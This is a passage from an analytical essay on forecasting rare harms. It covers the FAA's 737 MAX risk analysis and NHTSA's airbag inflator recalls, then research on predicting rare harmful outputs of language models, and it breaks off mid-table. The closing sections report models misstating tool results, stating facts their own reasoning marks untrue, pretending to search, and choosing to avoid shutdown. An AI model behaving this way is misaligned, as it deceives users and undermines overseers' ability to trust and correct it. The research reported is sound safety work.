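MCAS needed fixing despite the uncertainty about how often crews would fail to respond, because the lifetime forecast would have fallen below the guideline of 0.02 only if fewer than 1 crew in 77,000 failed. The uncertainty mattered greatly, however, in deciding whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime. If 1 crew in 200 failed, the expected deaths by July would have been just under the limit of 3, and if 1 in 10 failed, they would have been 18 times the limit. Better data on pilots would therefore have been valuable in December 2018, even though the lifetime forecast was far above the guideline.

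The forecast could be checked against the aircraft's own record. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the 737 MAX had been in service for about 17 months and the fleet had grown to about 240, which suggests roughly 170 aircraft-years of flying. The forecast's rate implies 0.02 crashes in that time, but there had been one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the directive gave later crews instructions that the Lion Air pilots did not have, and because the FAA would not have done the analysis without the crash. Still, anyone who accepted the forecast had to believe either that the first crash was a 1 in 50 event or that the directive had greatly reduced the risk. In the draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers always to compare their results with the historical record.

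The FAA also made the forecast before it fully understood the software. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, a month after the forecast.

AI developers make a similar assumption when they rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. If a hospital expects doctors to notice 99% of a model's wrong diagnoses and they notice only 90%, ten times as many errors will reach patients as expected. Developers can test the assumption beforehand by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

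### Who decides to ground an aircraft

Only the head of the FAA, the Administrator, can ground an aircraft. The National Academies note that FAA engineers have no specific threshold for when an aircraft should be grounded, "nor should they be provided" with one. The Academies think a TARAM result should inform the Administrator's decision but not be the only basis for it.

The closest thing to a grounding threshold is the guideline that aircraft should not carry passengers if the individual risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. This would be a poor safeguard for a large fleet, because 400 aircraft flying 8 hours a day at that level of risk would have about 12 crashes a year with no survivors. The 737 MAX had crashed twice in roughly 800,000 flight hours when it was grounded, which is about a quarter of the limit. A regulator who waited for the observed rate to reach the limit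 would have left the aircraft in service after the second crash.

A regulator that relies on an official's judgement instead of a fixed threshold has to make sure that the forecast reaches that official. The House committee could not establish which senior FAA officials knew of the December forecast. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the forecast's details. A month before the second crash, he and colleagues had described the first to DeFazio as a "one-off".

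AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General later reviewed the grounding and found that the FAA had waited after the second crash to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden internal recommendations. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday. The FAA can document this process without adopting a numerical threshold for grounding.

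Some FAA criteria don't depend on the predicted number of accidents. Under a 2021 manual from the agency's Seattle office, a foreseeable single failure that could cause a catastrophe makes a condition unsafe regardless of the TARAM result. The 737 MAX seems to meet this criterion, since a fault in one sensor could activate MCAS. Applying the rule doesn't require an estimate of how pilots will behave. But the rule determines only whether to order a correction, and the National Academies found that the manual based urgency solely on TARAM's numbers.

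### What the National Academies recommended on uncertainty

Under FAA guidance, analysts compared a single best estimate of risk with each guideline, and the National Academies found no explicit instructions for analysing how uncertain that estimate was. Analysts sometimes varied one input at a time to see how the result changed, but at their own discretion.

Changing one input at a time can miss a serious risk. Suppose the best estimate is 0.005 weighted events. If only the fault rate or only the pilot failure rate is three times as high as expected, the result is 0.015, which is below the guideline of 0.02. If both rates are three times as high, the result is 0.045, more than twice the guideline.

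The National Academies recommend varying all the inputs together. Engineers would give each input a probability distribution, draw thousands of random combinations, and calculate the risk for each. The spread of results shows how uncertain the risk estimate is. This is more useful here than a prediction interval for the number of crashes, because with 0.02 expected crashes there is a 98% chance of none, and the usual interval would run from zero to zero. When the expected count is this small, uncertainty about the parameters and the model matters far more than chance.

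The review board would then compare the whole range with the guideline. The board can accept the risk with reasonable confidence if the range lies entirely below the guideline, and reject the risk if the range lies entirely above it. If the guideline falls within the range, the National Academies suggest either collecting more data and improving the model, or giving more weight to other safety principles, such as safety margins and backup systems.

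This approach is neither an upper-bound nor a lower-bound rule, and it does not specify what to do while engineers collect the data. Any plausible range for the 737 MAX's lifetime forecast was above the guideline, so the case for a fix was clear. But a range for the deaths expected before July 2019 would have extended above and below the limit of 3. The FAA would still have had to compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes and choose between grounding the aircraft and letting them fly.

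The review set deadlines for several improvements:

- Within 12 months, the FAA should issue guidance on uncertainty in the inputs and models, with quantitative analysis where practical.
- Within 18 months, it should have a written protocol for how that uncertainty affects decisions.
- Within 18 months, it should begin an effort to measure how well flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform in different conditions.
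- Within 18 months, it should have methods for assessing the reliability of software, because TARAM had no documented way to put a probability on software errors.

The last of these may be the hardest. The nuclear and space industries have tried several methods of predicting software failures. The National Academies warn that methods based on testing need many tests, and that the test conditions may not match real use. Predictions about AI systems have the same weakness.

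The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis, the most relevant example, with the reviewers. They found that the agency had only one recognized expert in the method, and recommended that it study whether independent experts could check important analyses. Such experts might well have questioned the figure of 1 crew in 100.

### The revised handbook

The FAA has drafted a handbook to replace the 2011 version but does not appear to have issued it. A copy from November 2025 still had a placeholder for the issue date, and there is no sign of a final version since.

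In the draft, the FAA says that the guidelines are not thresholds that "limit or compel safety action". It wants risk to be the primary consideration, but a review board may consider other factors. The board is also supposed to consider its confidence in the numbers, which the FAA acknowledges "can vary widely".

The draft adopts some of what the National Academies asked for. When an input rests on judgement, the FAA recommends testing high and low values, particularly if the uncertainty is large, the possible accident is severe or the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. The FAA lists human reliability among the inputs to test. Engineers must describe in words how confident they are in each result.

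The FAA did not adopt the proposal to vary all the inputs together. It tells engineers to change only one or two inputs and to avoid setting all of them to their worst values at once, because doing so could draw attention to unrealistic worst cases. That is a fair objection to combining worst cases, but not to random sampling, where unlikely combinations are rare. If two inputs each have an independent 10% chance of being three times too low, both will be that low in about 1% of samples.

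Engineers are also not allowed to use deliberately cautious estimates, because these could make a fault look more dangerous than it is and divert resources from more dangerous faults. For a fault that has never occurred, they may divide 0.693 by the fleet's flight hours so far, which gives the rate at which there would have been a 50% chance of seeing no cases in that time. This estimate lies between those given by the Jeffreys and flat priors.

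Keeping caution out of the estimate makes sense if the board is cautious at the next step, when it weighs a false alarm against a missed danger. But the draft has no rule for that step. Given the same uncertain estimate, one board could order an emergency correction and another a routine one, and both would have followed the handbook.

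## Cars and consumer products: recalls ordered without a fixed number

The FAA has a written guideline for predicted accidents, but NHTSA, the car regulator, does not. Congress gave NHTSA the power to order a recall when a defect creates an "unreasonable risk", and left the courts to decide how many failures that takes. For the most dangerous defects, the courts have required very few. NHTSA relied on those rulings in 2023, when it proposed recalling about 51 million airbag inflators after seven had burst in crashes on American roads.

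### What makes a risk unreasonable

To order a recall under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which also applies to driverless cars, NHTSA must establish that a vehicle or part has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when an accident happens. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either requirement.

The leading case is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels* after the parts at issue. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government can prove a defect from a part's record of failures, without an engineering explanation, if it shows a "significant" number of them. *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that a significant number is one that is more than trivial,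 and need not be a large percentage of the vehicles. Once the government has shown such a number, the court presumes that the whole class of vehicles has the defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. The D.C. Circuit confirmed in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) that the record of failures can be enough by itself.

The number of failures that counts as more than trivial depends on the part. Judges consider how important the part is to safe driving, how the failures happened and sometimes how often competitors' parts fail. They disregard failures from ordinary age and wear, since nobody expects tyres or light bulbs to last for ever.

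A recall requires even fewer failures when the potential harm is severe. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit considered a carburetor defect that could set engines on fire. General Motors disputed that the defect posed an unreasonable risk, but the judges took a "commonsense" approach and ruled that when some fires are certain to happen, even a "negligible" number is too many. They also refused to delay a recall because of a forecast that injuries would decline. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1977 case about a steering part, the same court's majority held that a defect that makes a vital component fail is an unreasonable risk on its face. One judge agreed that General Motors' victory in the lower court should be overturned, but thought the case needed a retrial.

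For severe defects, these rulings amount to a predicted-count trigger set barely above zero, so the size of the forecast hardly matters. A forecast of two fires already implies an 86% chance of at least one, and it would lead to the same decision as a forecast of 200. The two sides can still dispute whether the past failures come from a defect that all the vehicles share, because otherwise there is little reason to expect more failures.

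### Seven ruptures in 49 million vehicles

An inflator is a metal canister that fills an air bag with gas within a fraction of a second. NHTSA's *Supplemental Initial Decision* (2024) covers a type that ARC Automotive designed. Between 2000 and June 2018, ARC made about 40 million and Delphi about 11 million under licence. Thirteen car companies installed them in about 49 million vehicles.

Both manufacturers joined the parts by friction welding, in which a machine spins one piece of metal against another until the heat melts them together. The process leaves waste metal called weld flash. If loose metal blocks the gas's only way out of the inflator, the pressure can build until the inflator bursts. A central tube then usually splits in two, and one half can shoot through the air bag into the driver's face or neck.

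NHTSA opened an investigation in July 2015 after learning of two ruptures. Five more ruptures followed in the United States, and each of the seven injured at least one person.

| Date | Vehicle | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 2002 Chrysler Town & Country | Exit blocked, in ARC's view by a piece of a broken manufacturing tool |
| April 2014 | 2004 Kia Optima | Excess pressure; exit clear afterwards, but there was debris in the bag large enough to block it |
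| September 2017 | 2011 Chevrolet Malibu | Weld failure; tube did not split |
| August 2021 | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Excess pressure; no blockage on X-rays; the driver died |
| October 2021 | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Material in the exit, possibly fabric from the headrest |
| December 2021 | 2016 Audi A3 e-tron | Excess pressure; upper half of the tube never found |
| March 2023 | 2017 Chevrolet Traverse | Exit completely blocked |

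At least four more inflators ruptured abroad, and one killed a driver in Canada in 2016. ARC also reported 34 ruptures in its routine tests, in which it sets off a sample of inflators from each production lot. NHTSA linked at least 23 of these to excess pressure or weak welds, as in the seven crashes. ARC quarantines a lot when an inflator fails the test, so most of the worst lots probably never reached drivers. The test ruptures are therefore better evidence of why inflators rupture than of how often they do so on the road.

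In April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC to recall all the inflators. ARC refused, calling the seven ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" that earlier, smaller recalls had dealt with. In September NHTSA issued an initial decision that all the inflators were defective, the formal step before an order. It held a public meeting in October, where a son of the driver killed in 2021 described the crash. In August 2024 it issued the supplemental decision, which gave its evidence in more detail and invited more comments.

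### From seven ruptures to a rate and a forecast

NHTSA does not routinely make statistical forecasts in defect cases. It made one here because ARC had argued that seven ruptures were too few in such a large population. NHTSA replied that an inflator can only burst when it deploys, so the ruptures should be compared with the number of past deployments. It first estimated 2.6 million deployments, or 1 rupture in about 371,000. In 2024 it revised the estimate to 1,349,802 deployments between 2000 and 2023, which nearly doubled the rate to 1 in 192,829.

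The revision came from better assumptions about exposure. NHTSA used separate deployment rates for driver and passenger air bags, changed how it accounted for scrapped vehicles and allowed for older cars being driven less. It also assumed that every inflator that deploys has the same chance of bursting, regardless of age. This assumption has some physical basis because the inflators are sealed, and a research firm that examined 329 of them for General Motors concluded that moisture was not a concern.

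The rate nearly doubled, but the predicted count may not have changed much. If NHTSA had overestimated past and future deployments by the same factor, correcting both estimates would leave the count the same, because the higher rate would apply to proportionally fewer future deployments. Accounting for older cars being driven less could even reduce the count, since it lowers the estimate of future deployments more than that of past ones.

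NHTSA put its projection of future ruptures in a separate report and based its legal argument on the rate and the severity of the injuries. It wrote that the analysis "is not a prediction of the future" and that the decision would stand without it. The decision itself contains neither a projected number nor a prediction interval, but the width of an interval can be roughly estimated. If as many inflators deploy in the coming years as deployed up to 2023, the simple prediction is seven more ruptures. Under the Jeffreys prior, the expected number is 7.5, with a 95% prediction interval of 1 to 16. Since one of the seven past ruptures was fatal, the best guess is about one further death, although a single death is a very weak basis for that estimate.

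An interval of 1 to 16 would be a problem for a regulator with a limit of 10, because the true number could be above or below the limit. It makes no difference to a regulator whose limit is barely above zero, because the chance of no further ruptures is less than 1%. Under the aircraft guideline, there would be no recall, because one expected death is below the three that the FAA tolerates over the life of a fleet of large airliners.

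The rate is just as uncertain. With seven events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 480,000 deployments to 1 in 94,000. The table shows how the estimate changes with the choice of events and exposure. Its last two rows are rough because they assume deployments were spread evenly across the 49 million vehicles.

| Calculation | Ruptures | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 2023 estimate | 7 | 2.6 million deployments | 1 in 371,000 |
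| NHTSA's 2024 estimate | 7 | 1.35 million deployments | 1 in 193,000 |
| Leaving out two ruptures with disputed causes | 5 | 1.35 million deployments | 1 in 270,000 |
| Per inflator made | 7 | 51 million inflators | 1 in 7.3 million |
| Models that General Motors recalled in May 2023 | 3 | 28,000 deployments | 1 in 9,000 |
| All other models | 4 | 1.32 million deployments | 1 in 331,000 |

### The manufacturers' objections

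ARC and several other commenters preferred the rupture rate per inflator made, partly because all the inflators could in principle deploy. General Motors added that NHTSA had used the total population in an earlier investigation of exhaust pipes. NHTSA answered that an exhaust pipe can cause harm without any triggering event, and that counting undeployed inflators would vastly understate both the rate and the predicted number of ruptures. NHTSA is right about the rate, but the predicted number would be too low only if an analyst multiplied the rate per inflator by the number of future deployments. Measuring both past and future exposure in inflator-years would give a count similar to NHTSA's.

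Manufacturers had also collected 918 of the inflators from salvage yards and set them off. None burst, and some commenters took this as evidence that there was no defect. NHTSA replied that nearly all 918 dated from 2001 to 2004 and came from only three car companies. More basically, the test was far too small. At NHTSA's rate, the chance of seeing even one rupture in 918 deployments was about 1 in 200. For a 95% chance, the manufacturers would have had to set off about 578,000 inflators. Developers who test an AI model for rare harms have the same difficulty, although running another prompt is much cheaper than destroying an inflator.

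Scans in the salvage programme showed debris intruding on the exit in seven of the inflators, yet all seven deployed normally. NHTSA treated this as proof that debris was common in the field. It also shows that debris usually isn't enough to cause a rupture, so something else must contribute.

The manufacturers' main objection was that nobody had found a root cause common to all the inflators. Kia called the rupture in its own car "an isolated case of unknown cause". Chrysler's parent company, FCA, wanted NHTSA to leave out the 2009 and 2017 ruptures, because the first seemed to involve a broken tool and the second a weak weld. NHTSA replied that it does not need a root cause under *Wheels*, and that BMW, General Motors and Volkswagen had themselves recalled small numbers of ARC inflators without identifying one. It also argued that the broken tool, the weak weld and the loose flash all came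 from friction welding.

The legal answer is strong. Regulators could rarely recall an AI model if they first had to explain its failure, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The factual answer depends on how broadly one describes the cause. "Friction welding without adequate inspection" covers all seven ruptures, but also millions of inflators that worked. "A scrap of weld flash in the exit" fits several ruptures well but fits the 2017 one badly.

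NHTSA had evidence of a shared problem. A group of manufacturers studied 14 test ruptures and found signs of a blocked exit in every one. In 2016 ARC, trying to reproduce the failure, burst 4 of 50 inflators. It identified five manufacturing variables that seemed to make a rupture more likely when they were out of limits, but later attempts to reproduce the failure more precisely failed. In August 2017 ARC began installing automatic cameras to look for debris, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 inflators because of what the cameras showed. NHTSA knew of no rupture on the road in an inflator that had passed this inspection, but those inflators were newer and had had less time to deploy, which could explain some of the difference.

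NHTSA also compared ARC's inflators with competitors' products. Apart from the Takata inflators already under recall, it found only one comparable U.S. rupture in an inflator that ARC had not designed. It started with 18 reports and reasonably excluded ten ruptures abroad, six substandard or imitation products and one disputed case. But without the number of deployments for each group, comparing seven ARC ruptures with one shows only that ARC's record looks unusual.

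The last major objection was cost. In *Wheels*, the judges had described balancing safety benefits against economic cost. NHTSA replied that the passage was about parts that wear out, whereas the industry designs inflators never to burst. The sums involved suggest why the manufacturers resisted. If 30 million of the inflators are still in use, each costs $100 to replace, and replacing them all would prevent seven ruptures, the recall would cost $3 billion, or more than $400 million for each rupture prevented. A regulator that weighed costs against expected harm would be very unlikely to order it. The carburetor ruling lets NHTSA act anyway, because the judges treated a small number of future fires as unacceptable without considering the cost of preventing each one.

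### Which inflators belong in the recall

With so few ruptures, identifying which inflators are dangerous is even harder than estimating the average rate. For example, none of the seven ruptures happened in a Ford. But if Fords accounted for a tenth of all deployments, we would expect only about 0.7 ruptures in them at the average rate, with about a 50% chance of none. The absence of ruptures would then be almost no evidence that Ford's inflators are safer. Ford had also recalled 650 vehicles in 2017, after an inflator deployed abnormally in a supplier's test.

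NHTSA held that no evidence justified treating any subgroup as more or less dangerous, and that the manufacturers had the burden of finding such evidence. The earlier recalls support its caution. Several covered only the production lot of an inflator that had burst, and each time an inflator outside the recalled group then burst.

The Traverse ruptures, however, suggest that some vehicles had a higher risk than others. *No Recall of 50 Million ARC Airbag Inflators, For Now* reports that General Motors recalled about 1 million vehicles in May 2023, covering the 2014 to 2017 Chevrolet Traverse and two related models. These were about 2% of the vehicles with ARC inflators but had accounted for three of the seven ruptures. If the 49 million vehicles were divided into groups of a million and every vehicle had the same risk, the probability that any group would have three or more of the seven ruptures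 would be only about 1 in 70. The calculation counts a cluster in any group because this one was picked out after the event, and some cluster will usually appear by chance. The recalled vehicles were also newer than most and had had fewer years in which to crash.

By the table's rough figures, inflators in the recalled models ruptured more than 30 times as often as the rest, so the assumption of a single rate is doubtful. The rest may still be unsafe, because the other four ruptures were in four different models from four car companies. A regulator could reasonably see two problems, a concentrated one that General Motors had already dealt with and a much rarer one spread across 48 million vehicles. In that case, the argument for recalling those remaining vehicles is based on only four ruptures.

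For a hosted AI model, the corresponding question is often easier, because every user of a version uses the same weights. The answer is less certain when other companies have modified the model or built products on it, since a flaw in the original may not remain in each of them.

### Why the proposed recall stalled

In August 2024, NHTSA wrote that it did not expect further analysis to do much to answer the remaining questions, and that investigating instead of recalling had a significant downside. But in December, according to *No Recall of 50 Million ARC Airbag Inflators, For Now*, the agency said it would spend more time on the engineering details before any recall. Its finding of a defect was still only initial, more than nine years after the investigation began.

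The retreat is easier to defend as a decision under uncertainty than as a reading of the case law. Four inflators ruptured from 2021 to 2023, so each year of delay might allow one or two more ruptures. An investigation that narrowed the recall from tens of millions of vehicles to a few million would save billions of dollars and let manufacturers replace the most dangerous inflators first. But eight years of study had not identified a more dangerous group beyond the General Motors models, and owners waiting for an answer cannot tell whether their inflator is dangerous.

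NHTSA could have handled the two problems separately, for instance by ordering manufacturers to recover and scan a large random sample of inflators of every type while limiting the first recall to the models with the highest estimated rate. The Act makes this awkward because a defect decision leads to notifying owners and offering a free remedy. The Act has no equivalent of the intermediate measures available for a hosted AI model, such as restricted access.

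### General Motors' petition over Takata inflators

General Motors accused NHTSA of inconsistency, because in 2020 the agency had rejected a much more sophisticated forecast from the company. The forecast covered inflators made by Takata, about 67 million of which are under recall in the United States. Their propellant degrades with age and can then burn so violently that the inflator bursts. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall on the grounds that a defect is inconsequential to safety, and General Motors asked for this for nearly 5.9 million trucks and sport utility vehicles.

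Forecasting Takata ruptures required a model of ageing. The *Predictive Aging Model Final Report* by NGIS, an aerospace company that studied the inflators, includes failure-probability curves for seven types of inflator and accounts for climate differences between cities. The model is closer to the Weibull forecasts for bearings and tubes than to the constant rate in the ARC case, and it shares their weakness when extended to vehicles older than any yet tested.

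Testing could not easily settle the matter either. In an expert report on the petition, Blomquist points out that many types of defective Takata inflator burst less than 1% of the time, so a small test programme can miss the problem. At a rate of 1%, an engineer would need to test about 300 inflators to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rupture. Testing 300 is practical, unlike the 578,000 needed for ARC's inflators, but the sample has to include inflators as old and as exposed to heat and humidity as those that will be on the road in future.

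NHTSA denied the petition in November 2020. It later said that one measure of the risk was the probability that at least one air bag would rupture among the thousands of deployments expected in the 5.9 million vehicles. Like a total count, this measure rises with the size of the fleet. At the ARC rate, the chance of at least one rupture is 5% in 10,000 deployments and over 99% in a million. A company with a larger fleet would therefore be more likely to lose its petition.

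NHTSA responded to the charge of inconsistency by saying that the two forecasts served different purposes. In the Takata case, everyone had accepted that there was a defect, and General Motors was trying to prove it harmless. In the ARC case, the forecast only supplemented engineering evidence of a defect. The distinction is sound, and NHTSA also treated uncertainty consistently. In both cases, it decided against the manufacturer when the evidence did not rule out a severe outcome, much as it would have under an upper-bound rule.

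### Risk classes for medical and consumer products

Regulators of medical and consumer products tend to classify risks by severity and probability instead of forecasting the number of harms. The FDA sorts recalls of drugs and medical devices into three classes. Class I is for products with a "reasonable probability" of causing death or serious harm to health. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or whose probability of causing serious harm is "remote". Class III is for products unlikely to cause any harm.

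None of these phrases specifies a number or takes the size of the population into account. An inflator that bursts once in 193,000 deployments would fit "remote" better than "reasonable", so it would probably fall in Class II. The classes also have a narrower purpose than NHTSA's test. In most cases a company has already decided to recall the product, and the class indicates how urgent the recall is and how far it should reach.

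The European Commission's grid for consumer products does set numerical thresholds. For a potentially fatal harm, the threshold for a serious risk is a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the ARC inflators would fall far short of it. By 2023, about 1 in 7 million of them had burst in the United States. Even if the number of bursts doubled before the last of the vehicles was scrapped, the lifetime probability would be about 1 in 3.6 million, which is a low risk on the grid. Britain's method could give a different result because it also includes the number of items in use.

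Under the Commission's 2019 guidelines, the assessor handles uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis, trying higher and lower inputs to see whether the risk level changes. For the ARC inflators, a probability ten times as high would raise the rating from low to medium, but would still be well below the threshold for a serious risk. The assessor could therefore be confident that the risk was not serious, but not that it was low. For a product closer to the serious threshold, the analysis would show that even ruling out a serious risk depends on a guess, and would show which input to investigate.

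A sensitivity analysis can still miss an error in the choice of population, so the assessor would also have to repeat the calculation for subgroups, starting with the models that seem worst. For the million vehicles that General Motors recalled in 2023, three ruptures give a probability of about 1 in 330,000 so far. That is more than 20 times the average for all ARC inflators, but both are far below the Commission's threshold for a serious risk.

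## Experiments that forecast harmful outputs of language models

NHTSA could estimate the number of future ruptures from seven that had already happened on the road. A developer about to release a language model has no such record and can rarely get one from testing. If a chat service causes one serious harm in every 10 million sessions, the developer would need about 30 million test sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests, and in 2026 OpenAI compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what the models did in real use.

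### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same query 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester who asks each query once learns only whether the model passed or failed. With the elicitation probability, the tester also knows how likely a query that passed is to get a harmful answer if asked again.

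The riskiest of 100,000 queries will usually be worse than the riskiest of 1,000, because a larger set has more chances to include an unusual one. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
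2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
3. Extend the line to larger numbers of queries. One query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, so that score is

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this formula, but the line in step 2 gives a plus sign.

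Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10⁴. Between these two levels, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

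The straight line is an assumption, like the choice of a Weibull curve for product lifetimes. Theory gives some reason to expect a straight line for the very highest scores, but ten scores from a small test may not be far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues used the fitted line to forecast three quantities:

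- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when users send n queries and the model answers each one once.

If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

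Aggregate risk is the closest of these measures to a predicted count, but it can't exceed 100%. If every probability is small, an aggregate risk of 63% corresponds to one expected harmful output and 95% to three. Expected counts of 60 and 600 both give an aggregate risk of almost 100%. The measure would therefore suit a trigger set barely above zero, like the one US courts apply to severe car defects, but it would not help a regulator decide whether a service will exceed a limit of 50 harmful outputs.

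### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out harmful information. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer a query with one particular harmful sentence, then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

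The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The baseline did worse because it extrapolated from typical queries, while the extreme-value method used only the riskiest ones.

The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

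| Measure | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 50-fold | about 240-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

An average error of 50-fold seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts falling within tenfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors probably matter little, since mistaking a probability of 1 in a trillion for 1 in a billion would seldom change a decision.

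Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error in worst-query risk from about 100-fold to about 20-fold. The error in aggregate risk grew surprisingly little with longer extrapolations, from about 14-fold for 10,000 queries to 23-fold for 500,000. But a forecast from 1,000 test queries to the chat service's 600 million sessions would have to extrapolate about a thousand times further than that.

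Part of the error came from the random choice of test queries. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets, the typical error fell from about 6-fold to 2.4-fold.

Counting only one exact sentence misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also studied multiple-choice questions on which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead to such a choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average. These were small sets of artificial questions, and a model's choice between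 two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

The forecasts also lack prediction intervals, which is a more serious gap for a recall decision. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Without these estimates, a regulator cannot apply an upper-bound or lower-bound rule and has only the average errors from past experiments as a guide.

### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

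The extreme-value method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected the estimate for the alteration.

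The correction weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version used for sampling. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

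Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates on five open-weight models with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They left out queries for which 10,000 brute-force samples had produced no harmful outputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest outputs. The brute-force estimates were also uncertain. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples suggest a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 550.

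Repeated sampling alone changed how safe the models looked. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers took about 1,000 samples per request.

Small changes in wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. For one request, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who measured only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the reworded request by a factor of about 2 million.

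The researchers then used measurements on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random and almost every request had versions in both groups. The risk would be harder to predict for a new kind of request.

Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which a regulator may not have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. It breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts produce long answers, 10% of those produce very long ones, and 10% of those produce extremely long ones, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an extremely long answer. The tester never has to measure anything rarer than 1 in 10. Eshra and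 colleagues estimated how often 12 models would produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 queries. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another sampling method whose estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. But realistic examples of a rare failure are still difficult to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared earlier methods for training a model to generate such examples, and none beat a simple baseline that collects genuine cases by brute force and trains the model on them.

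### Forecasts checked against real use

In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the earlier model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model.

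The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table gives rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
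| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

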